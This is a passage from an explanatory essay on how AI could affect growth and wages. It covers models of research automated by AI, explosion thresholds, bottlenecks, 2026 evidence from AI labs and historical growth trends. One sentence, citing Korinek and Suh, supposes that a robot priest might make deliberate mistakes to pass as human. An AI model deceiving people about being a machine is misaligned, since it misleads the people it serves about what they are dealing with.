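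Compute may not keep growing that fast for 18 years, given how much electricity it would need. If it levelled off before then, people could indefinitely keep the physical tasks that take a lot of compute to automate, as Bara also shows. The cost of robot bodies could also keep these tasks with people, but the calculation leaves it out.

### Work that people want a person to do

Restrepo's cap on wages does not hold if customers specifically want a human to do the work, because no amount of compute can then replace the worker. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is part of what spectators pay to see.

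Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that many people could work in what he calls the relational sector, which includes teachers, nurses, therapists and craftspeople. As automation makes other goods cheap, people become richer in real terms and spend more on the things rich people want. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, though people eat no less. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes explain over three quarters of such shifts between industries, and changing prices about a quarter. The richest fifth of US households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap is wider for dining out, entertainment and education.

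In an experiment with Graelin Mandel, Imas asked people to bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a person, compared with 21% for one made by AI. This is decent evidence that people see AI-made art as less exclusive, but we can't infer much from it about whether a patient would pay extra for a human nurse. Imas concedes that labour's share could fall a long way, and claims only that it won't fall to zero.

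In a 2026 interview with Imas and Trammell, Patel raised the problem that money flows out of this sector, because people who serve each other coffee also buy machine-made goods, while fully automated factories don't buy coffee. Trammell added that new products could absorb the extra income. As people grew richer in the past, they invented thousands of new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. A Mongolian centuries ago might instead have expected richer descendants to tire of yurts and yogurt and spend everything on singers. Trammell expects new products to absorb spending again, although he thinks it could go either way. Imas agreed that the variety of new automated goods is crucial, and said that nobody has good data on how much customers would pay to keep a person involved.

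Workers could still earn high wages from a small share of a huge economy, as in Hanson's variation where people keep some jobs, but only if that share stops falling. If it shrank as fast as output grew, wages would never rise.

A preference for people may also weaken as machines improve. Korinek and Suh expect society to reserve some "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, for people. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything. But they add that human judges may become hard to defend if AI judges are demonstrably fairer, and that a robot priest might make deliberate mistakes to pass as human.

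## Models of research carried out by AI copies

A copy that does research can be worth far more than a copy that makes goods, because everyone can use what it discovers. Suppose a company runs 7 million digital workers. Adding an AI accountant gives it one more worker, but if an AI researcher finds a way to run the same models with 1% less compute, the company can run about 70,000 more workers on the same chips.

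Research also has drawbacks that production lacks. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, observes that doubling every input to a factory can at least double its output, but doubling the number of research teams may not double the number of discoveries, because two teams can make the same one. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Whether AI research would make growth accelerate depends on whether a growing supply of researchers can outweigh these drawbacks.

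### When self-improvement accelerates

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling S doubles the number of digital workers a given set of chips can run. Growth models, including Restrepo's, usually describe research like this:

rate of change of S = S^(1−β) × research effort

β measures diminishing returns to research. If β is zero, a research staff of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year, so S grows exponentially. If β is positive, the same staff achieves a smaller percentage each year. If β is negative, old discoveries make new ones so much easier that even a constant staff produces an explosion. Estimates of β are usually positive, which is why human research slows down unless the number of researchers keeps growing.

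Copies change the result because the research effort now depends on S. If AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling S also doubles the number of researchers:

rate of change of S = S^(1−β) × S = S^(2−β)

The dividing line between slowing down and exploding moves from β = 0 to β = 1. In the table, the first doubling of S always takes a year.

| Who does the research | β | Time taken by each of the first four doublings |
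|---|---|---|
| A constant number of people | 1 | 1, 2, 4 and 8 years |
| Copies on fixed chips | 2 | 1, 2, 4 and 8 years |
| Copies on fixed chips | 1 | 1 year each |
| Copies on fixed chips | 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months |

In the last row, the whole infinite series of doublings takes about 41 months, so this is a Type II explosion.

Economists can estimate β from a field's history by dividing the growth rate of its research effort by the growth rate of its technology. If both have grown by 10% a year, β is 1. If the technology has improved faster than the effort has grown, β is below 1, and the simple model predicts an explosion once copies do all the research.

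### The explosion condition

AI could improve other technologies as well as AI software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research that help one another. Better software and cheaper chips both increase the number of AI researchers, and a richer economy can pay for more of them. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and colleagues estimate β, which measures how steeply returns diminish, at 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research.

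To see how the condition works, suppose AI labour rises by 1%. If AI does a fraction f of the research in a field, research effort there rises by f%, and the field's technology eventually improves by f/β %. The next table shows how much extra AI labour each loop eventually produces.

| What AI helps to do | Further rise in AI labour (%) |
|---|---|
| Software research | f / 1 = f |
| Hardware research | f / 0.2 = 5f |
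| General research | f / (3.1 × 0.6) = 0.54f |
| Producing goods and services | f |

The 0.6 is labour's approximate share of income. A 1% improvement in general technology eventually raises output by about 1.7% (1/0.6), because higher output also pays for more machines. Automating a fraction f of ordinary production raises output by f%. The calculation assumes that spending on chips rises in proportion to output.

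If the total is greater than 1, each increase in AI labour leads to a larger one and growth explodes. With the same degree of automation everywhere, the condition is:

f × (1 + 5 + 0.54 + 1) > 1

This holds when f is above 13%. The same sum gives the other thresholds.

| Where AI does part of the work | Total | Automation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.54f | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | 17% |
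| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software research only | f | Over 100% |

The first three rows agree with the thresholds that Davidson and colleagues report. In the last row, fully automated software research by itself reaches the dividing line but doesn't cross it, so software would improve exponentially, as it does in the earlier table when copies do the research and β is 1.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The feedback total in that case, using the sum above, is 1.33. Since output can't really become infinite, the six years are best read as the time until growth leaves the range in which the model makes sense.

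The thresholds are surprisingly low, mainly because the estimated β for hardware is low. A β of 0.2 means that chips have improved by about 5% for every 1% increase in research effort. If β for hardware were 1, as it is for software, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13% to 28%, and automating hardware research alone would never be enough. Past progress in chips relied heavily on making transistors smaller, so it may be too optimistic a guide to future progress.

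Growth can also take a long time to speed up after a threshold is crossed. If AI did 21% of hardware research and nothing else, each 1% of extra AI labour would lead to a further 1.05%. The increase would take about 14 rounds to double. Each round takes time because a new chip has to be designed, manufactured and installed before it can run any researchers. If a round took five years, the doubling would take about 70 years.

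### How solid the software estimate is

The six-year simulation depends on software's β being close to 1. If β were 1.5, the feedback total would fall from 1.33 to 0.99, just below the threshold for an explosion. The software loop is also the fastest, because a better algorithm can spread to every chip without new factories.

The historical estimate may overstate what researchers could achieve on fixed chips, because some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. If companies had been discovering such techniques while their compute was growing, some of the apparent progress in software would be due to the extra compute. Davidson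 accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion driven by software alone, but he thinks the effect is small, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. Only the companies have the data that would settle this, and he asks them to publish it.

Some progress in software comes from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of published model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, or about 51% a year, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, or about 24% a year. AI copies could speed up the filtering of existing text, but they might do less to speed up the collection of new data from laboratories or human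 experts. The experiment probably understates the value of better designs, because it used small training runs and some designs help only in large ones.

### Research tasks that AI can't do

The threshold calculations assume that 1% more AI labour always raises research effort by f%, however abundant AI labour becomes. This overstates the effect of adding AI labour if research has bottleneck tasks. For example, a laboratory with unlimited data analysis but only one microscope will soon be limited by how fast the microscope produces data.

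Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much such tasks limit the speed of research on a fixed budget. In his main example, machines already do half of all research tasks, people receive two thirds of research spending, and tasks combine in the same way as in Amdahl's law. If people keep a fraction p of the tasks they do now, then however good the machines become:

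largest possible speed-up = 1 / (2p/3)²

| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

If people kept all their present tasks, even infinitely capable machines would make research only slightly more than twice as fast. If AI could improve only half of what machines do now, with the rest done by equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges, research would be 1.44 times as fast.

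Jones defines AI as transformative for a field if it makes progress ten times faster. To do this, AI would have to take over at least about half of people's research tasks, and with only half it would have to be infinitely productive. If AI took over 60%, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now, and at 80%, about 10 times. AI that does nearly all research tasks fairly well would therefore speed up research more than AI that does half of them extremely well.

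Jones judges how strong the bottlenecks are partly from estimates for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Those estimates come from comparing human teams, so they may not apply to machines. His more persuasive evidence is that a computer can do in a minute a regression calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. Bottlenecks are likely to be weaker in pure mathematics and software, where thinking is nearly all of the work, than in drug development or particle physics.

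Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Jones's formula helps explain why, because each year that AI took over half of the remaining human tasks, p would halve and the largest possible speed-up would quadruple. But if AI took over half of people's tasks and then could take over no more, research could speed up at most ninefold, and diminishing returns would gradually wear away the gain. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether some research tasks will stay hard to automate for a long time.

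### Too many researchers at once

Trammell's objection would apply even if AI could do every research task. Standard models assume that enough researchers can make technology advance arbitrarily fast at any moment. Trammell thinks this is implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and then start again with what they have learned.

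AI research has the same problem. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but don't necessarily finish each one sooner. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, share their results and combine them. Trammell calls whatever helps with this "parallelization technology", such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents, or perhaps a simulator good enough for a factory to test many changes at once. Useful research effort is limited by the number of researchers or by this technology, whichever is scarcer.

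Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 AI researchers and could make good use of 100,000. The number of researchers grows tenfold each year, while the number it can use doubles.

| Year | AI researchers | Number it can use | Useful researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| 4 | 10,000,000 | 1,600,000 | 1,600,000 |

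For two years the limit makes no difference, so measuring the returns to extra researchers during that time would not reveal it. From the fourth year, useful effort only doubles annually. The long-run outcome depends on how fast the limit rises, and Trammell distinguishes three cases.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Result of automating research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the supply of research effort | An explosion, as in the standard models |
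| Slower than that, but faster than technology in general | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Possibly faster growth, but no endless acceleration |

A low β is therefore no longer enough to predict an explosion, but a high β still rules out an explosion from software improving itself on a fixed stock of chips.

Since copies can share what they know, they should be easier to coordinate than people, and Trammell expects a large one-time rise in the number of researchers a project can use. But copies tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that physicists might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones. He also thinks each copy could become a better researcher, which would help even if no project could use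 more copies.

Hardly anyone has studied how many AI researchers a project can use. Trammell proposes giving the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed time. The group size at which extra agents mostly duplicated work would show the limit, and repeating the test with better coordination software would show how fast that limit can rise. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he doubts that we can use past growth rates to predict when.

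### Faster growth without an explosion

Restrepo reaches a calmer conclusion with no limit on how many researchers can work at once. He extends his production model to science, so that compute can do all the research as well as all the ordinary work. Technology then keeps improving even if the human population shrinks, because research no longer depends on the number of people. In the long run:

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

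Output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as compute. The 1 comes from using more compute in production, and the 1/β comes from the better technology that results from using compute for research. If compute grows by 20% a year and β is 3.1, output grows by about 26% a year. If β is 1, output grows by 40% a year. In both cases, research done by AI makes growth faster, but the growth rate stays constant.

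Restrepo also calculates what share of its compute a society should devote to research. The best long-run share is about 23% when β is 3.1 and 48% when β is 1, given the same 20% growth, a 2% annual discount on future wellbeing and a common assumption about how much an extra dollar is worth to richer people. The share should start higher if science has fallen behind what the available compute could support.

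Growth doesn't explode in this model because Restrepo assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate, whatever happens to the rest of the economy. If society instead spent a constant share of output on compute, at a constant price, steady growth would require compute and output to grow at the same rate. But in Restrepo's formula output always grows faster than compute, so growth would have to accelerate for any positive β. Similarly, in the explosion condition of Davidson and colleagues, fully automated production alone contributes 1 to the total, and any automated research raises it further.

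The two models differ mainly in where compute comes from. A fixed rate is reasonable while chip plants and power stations take years to build, as the memory shortage of 2026 suggests. It is less convincing for the long run, when AI could design and build the plants.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much of its research is done by AI. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put the median at $2,400 a day in November, or about $600,000 over a working year.

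In October, OpenAI's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks in the code that serves models to users.

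The 46% figure and the 17% threshold measure different things, so comparing them does not show that an explosion has begun. The 46% covers tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to hand over, while the threshold is a share of all research, including work on chips. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents did in August. Longer tasks also needed more supervision, and people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take four to eight hours.

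Jones's formulas give a rough estimate of how much faster research would be if AI had fully taken over 46% of people's research tasks. It would be about 1.4 times as fast if AI did those tasks only as cost-effectively as machines do their present ones, and at most 7.7 times as fast if machines became infinitely productive. The actual speedup at OpenAI could be below that range, because agents haven't fully taken over those tasks.

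More direct measures of research activity are hard to interpret. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but it also had much more compute than a year earlier. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. That gain is large but well short of eightfold, and a company's overall progress could rise by even less if experiments have to wait for chips.

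OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will become the important bottlenecks, and that compute will matter more as other limits ease. Compute is already valuable enough that researchers quickly reuse it when it becomes free. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model because of a security problem, and the computing time for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

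If compute is scarce, an AI that chose experiments well would be especially useful. Learning twice as much from each experiment would help a laboratory as much as doubling the number of chips it has for experiments, and the laboratory could copy the skill to every project.

Deciding which problems are worth years of a company's compute may be harder for AI to learn, because it takes much longer to find out whether the choice was good. In September, OpenAI reported that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

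### A sudden improvement in pretraining

Progress in the models themselves is a better test than activity. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of this loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

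The timing fits the idea that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but it also fits a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) notes that the break coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming together. According to gw, OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could have applied the accumulated human research and its much larger stock of chips within a few months. A sevenfold change over such a short period needn't mean that anyone was doing research seven times as fast.

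Broader measures of ability don't show the same break. METR's researchers have suggested that this discrepancy could arise because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Loss also doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

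Reinforcement learning may explain another apparent acceleration. Using scores that combine many benchmarks, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, before agents could do much research, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup, which many people credit to coding agents, could instead be the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier.

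That explanation can't account for the fall in pretraining loss, because loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The main alternative to AI-driven research as an explanation is therefore the backlog that gw describes, which would eventually run out. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027 without an equally unusual increase in compute, the case that AI is speeding up its own development will be much stronger.

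## Evidence from past growth and past automation

The past offers evidence both for and against a large acceleration in growth. Over thousands of years, the world economy has grown faster as it has become larger. Yet income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor computers changed that rate for long.

### Growth eras since the Stone Age

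Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) suggested that within about 50 years, the world economy's doubling time might fall from 15 years to between one month and four years. The forecast came from treating history as a series of eras, each with its own steady growth rate. A new era begins when a small, fast-growing part of the economy outgrows the rest, as farming outgrew hunting. The table gives the doubling times from the 2000 revision of Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*.

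| Era | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

If growth sped up in the next era by either of the same two factors, the economy would double every 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. Another version of the model, which fits the data almost as well, gives doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years.

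The date of the next era is even less certain. If the industrial era multiplies output by as much as one of the two eras before it, the next era should have begun in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting gives 2067 or 2075. When Hanson tested the method by fitting it only to data from before 1900, it gave nearly the same doubling time for industry but put the start of the industrial era 40 years later. In another essay from June 1998, *Is a singularity just around the corner*, Hanson instead used a model of saving and investment, which put fast growth about a century and a half away.

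### A curve that reaches infinity

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted one continuous curve to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The growth rate on this curve rises with the size of the economy:

growth rate = constant × output^0.55

Each time output doubles, the growth rate rises by 46%, so the next doubling takes about two thirds as long. This is a Type II explosion, and Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The growth rate on such a curve is 1 / (0.55 × years left), which gives these continuous rates:

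| Year | Years left | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | about 12,000 | 0.015% |
| 1000 | 1,047 | 0.17% |
| 1820 | 227 | 0.8% |
| 2019 | 28 | 6.5% |
| 2040 | 7 | 26% |

The curve fits the broad shape of history well but fits recent decades poorly. World output took 19 years to double after 2000, growing less than 4% a year. That is well below the 6.5% in the table, and even further from the six-year doubling that Hanson's model predicts for a mature industrial era.

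The curve also underpredicts output during the Industrial Revolution. When Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated later output, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output was surprisingly high again in 1870 and 1913. This looks more like Hanson's separate eras than one smooth acceleration.

In the longer technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman puts the chance that growth never explodes at about 1 in 10^69. That estimate is conditional on the equation having the right form, which is the main thing in doubt.

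### More people, more ideas

A similar forecast has already failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to 2,000 years of world population, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. But as Roodman notes, the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

The forecast failed because the process that produced the curve had changed. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so a better way of growing wheat mainly increased the population. A larger population had more ideas, and everyone could use a good idea at the same time.

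Suppose 1,000 farmers have one good idea a century, and each idea raises the harvest by 10%. The larger harvest feeds 1,100 farmers, who would have ideas 10% more often if ideas stayed as easy to find. If each idea makes the next one 5% harder to find, ideas still come about 5% faster than before and growth accelerates, but if each makes the next 15% harder to find, growth slows.

The loop weakened when richer people stopped having more children, so growing output no longer led to a larger population of potential researchers. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that if ideas keep getting harder to find, steady growth needs an exponentially growing population. On that view, it isn't surprising that growth has not sped up since 1880.

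Roodman finds it puzzling that US income per person kept growing steadily while population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (not Benjamin Jones, whose formula for bottlenecks in research appeared earlier) offers a partial explanation, covering the years since 1950. He estimates that population growth explains only about 20% of US growth in that period, and that the rest came from more education, better use of people's talents and a rising share of people doing research. None of these can rise for ever, so growth could slow down, though Jones adds that it could speed up if machines replace people in producing ideas.

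AI workers that can be copied might restore the loop, because a richer economy could run more AI researchers whether or not people had more children. The loop could also run faster than before, since copies don't need years to grow up.

A reader who commented on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* thought it natural for a model of early growth to stop working at some point and saw little reason to puzzle over it. That is a good reason not to extend the old curve to 2047, but it doesn't count against the argument that AI could bring back the conditions in which the curve worked.

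### What the ancient figures can support

The early data are poor. Estimates of output before about 1800 are mostly estimates of population, so they provide little separate evidence about production. Roodman's figure for world output in 10,000 BC, for example, is $1.6 billion, which is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. One widely used set of population figures includes some guesses, by its compilers' own admission.

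For the hunting era, before 10,000 BC, Hanson used only two population estimates: about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. His estimate of the speed-up from hunting to farming, and therefore his forecast of a 1.3-week doubling time, relies heavily on them.

Better data might still not show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a series of eras. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats only one claim as undisputed, which is that growth has been dramatically faster in the last 200 years than before. This is good evidence that the growth rate can rise a great deal, but very weak evidence about when that might happen again.

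### Two per cent a year

The second reading of history starts with the fact that modern growth has been steady. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) notes that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

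In a May 2026 talk, Jones suggested that electricity, engines and semiconductors may have kept growth from slowing, so steady growth doesn't mean that these inventions achieved little. AI could be the next invention that keeps growth at 2% for a while.

Computers have become so cheap that they now account for a smaller share of national income. That share rose from 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computers could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have bought enough of them to raise the share. The fall suggests that other inputs, including people's time, limited what computers could achieve.

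### When one task becomes free

A clinic's work consists of diagnosis and nursing, and each accounts for half its costs. Better diagnosis can save some nursing but can't replace it. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, the number of patients the clinic can treat is:

patients = 2 / (1/diagnosis + 1/nursing)

Both start at 100. The table shows what happens if AI expands diagnosis while nursing stays the same.

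| Diagnosis | Patients treated | Share of income paid for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 200 | 133 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 182 | 9% |
| Unlimited | 200 | 0% |

Even unlimited free diagnosis can at most double the number of patients, because nursing is now the bottleneck task, or "weak link". Economists also use the term "O-ring" models, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The last column follows the same pattern as computers, which do more and more work but account for a falling share of income.

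Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula for this limit. If a task now receives a share s of income, and e is the elasticity between tasks, making it free multiplies output by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(e / (1 − e))

| What becomes free | Share of income | e = 0.3 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive work | One third | +19% | +50% | +238% |

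Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Studies usually put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the elasticity between tasks should be lower than the one between capital and labour, because firms can also substitute capital for labour by switching a task from people to machines. The table shows how sensitive the results are to the elasticity chosen.

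Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) attributes the 19% gain to replacing half of all economic inputs. This appears to be a mistake, since replacing half would give 35% under the formula. Cognitive work receives about half of labour's income, or a third of all income.

The 19% estimate also leaves out any work the displaced workers might do next. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already doing them, the labour available for those tasks would double. The same production function then gives a gain of 48%, and building more machines for the other tasks would raise it further. The 19% estimate is therefore better suited to the first years after a sudden change than to the long run.

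### How constant automation can produce steady growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use weak links to explain how machines could keep taking over work without changing the growth rate. People do some tasks and machines do the rest, and the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Automating another task gives machines more to do, which raises capital's share of income. But as machines multiply, what they make becomes cheaper, which lowers that share.

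The second effect is a form of Baumol's cost disease. As farming and manufacturing become more productive, their products get cheaper and people spend a larger share of their income on things that are hard to produce more efficiently, such as many services.

The two effects can balance. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, and there is no other technological progress, then in the long run:

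growth = fraction of remaining tasks automated each year / (1 − e)

With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces growth of 2% a year. After a century, people would do only 37% of the tasks they started with. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, people still end up with about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks they do are essential and scarce.

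This fits the last 150 years well, but it doesn't imply that growth must stay at 2%. If AI raised the yearly fraction from 1% to 5%, growth would rise to 10%, as long as people saved enough to build the machines.

### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti estimate how fast American business has automated since 1950. No official statistics record when machines took over each task, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks for each industry and judge how far each had been automated at different dates. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and on average they took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

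Productivity growth here means growth in output beyond what extra workers and machines would explain. Jones and Tonetti divide it into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline covers people getting better at the tasks they still do and progress from other sources. Jones and Tonetti calculate it by subtracting automation's contribution from the growth in labour's effectiveness, which was 2.3% a year. Automation concentrates people on fewer tasks, which should by itself contribute 1.7 / (1 − 0.3), or about 2.4% a year. That leaves a baseline of about −0.1% a year.

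Productivity grew by 1.2% a year, and capital received 35% of income on average. Machines must therefore have improved faster than people by at least (1.2 + 0.1) / 0.35, or about 3.7 percentage points a year (3.6 with unrounded figures).

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. A country that kept making better looms and tractors but left typing and bookkeeping to people would soon have had plenty of cloth and wheat, but clerical work would have limited its growth.

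The 87% estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. It falls to 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134% with an elasticity of 0.5, which implies that productivity would have fallen without further automation. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the method can no longer show that automation mattered. An earlier version of the research, which Jones and Tonetti discussed in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributed about half of past growth to automation.

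### Growth could explode, but slowly

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth in a model where automation speeds up research and research leads to more automation. If machines keep improving at the average pace for American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is just 13% higher than it would be without the acceleration.

In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones raises the 2040 growth figure to 13% in slides from May 2026.

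As in the models of AI research, growth explodes if the total feedback is greater than 1. Jones and Tonetti put it at 0.95 in the slow simulation and 2.06 in the fast one. Since 0.95 is close to the threshold, slightly faster automation would cross it. But crossing it need not bring rapid growth soon, because even with feedback of 2.06, the economy takes about 40 years to automate its weak links.

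Jones concludes that growth "could indeed explode — but slowly". He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Harm could come sooner than the benefits, because damaging a single link can break a chain. For example, an AI that is superb only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before it made everyone rich.

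### Machines that leave no human bottleneck

Every past machine left people with essential work to do. Electric motors still needed operators, and computers still needed someone to choose the problem. Human-level AI could do that work too, so the slow growth of human labour would no longer limit output. This is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth explodes only after the last weak links disappear.

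The dispute is therefore mostly about timing. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) likewise attributes the gap between economists and AI researchers largely to their views on bottlenecks. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest simulation, because it expects earlier automation.

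Some bottlenecks are unrelated to human labour. Hanson's 1998 essay on the singularity lists land, raw materials, energy and regulatory approval among them. In its example, making electricity almost free to generate would have only a minor effect at first, because most of the price pays for delivery. Human-level AI could build power lines, but this would still take time and materials.

History is fair evidence of what happens when machines do part of the work extremely well. Computers are the best example, and they did not raise growth above its earlier rate for long. No past economy had machines that could do everything, and growth figures may be slow to show whether such an economy is coming. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, an economy that will eventually automate every task and one that never automates the last 3% have indistinguishable growth for 75 years.

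How fast machines take over human tasks would be an earlier sign. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. For that share to fall to 1% in ten years, machines would have to take over about a quarter of the remaining tasks every year, roughly 15 times the average pace since 1950.

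## Evidence from AI in paid work so far

In November 2026, the best AI agent completed 41.3% of a set of real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who originally did them, up from 2.5% for the best agent in October 2025. Most of the growth models assume AI that can do every job, which no system can do yet. AI is quickly getting closer to that level in work that researchers can test, but US statistics show no clear sign of this progress.

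### Real projects from freelancers

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* to measure how often an AI agent could replace a freelancer. They collected 240 finished projects, mostly by paying freelancers on the website Upwork for samples of their past work. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, jewellery designs, computer games and data analysis. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633.

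An agent gets the client's brief and files, can't ask questions, and hands in its work. Three human evaluators then compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. There is no partial credit, so an agent that does nine tenths of a project well scores nothing for it, even if a person could finish the rest in an hour.

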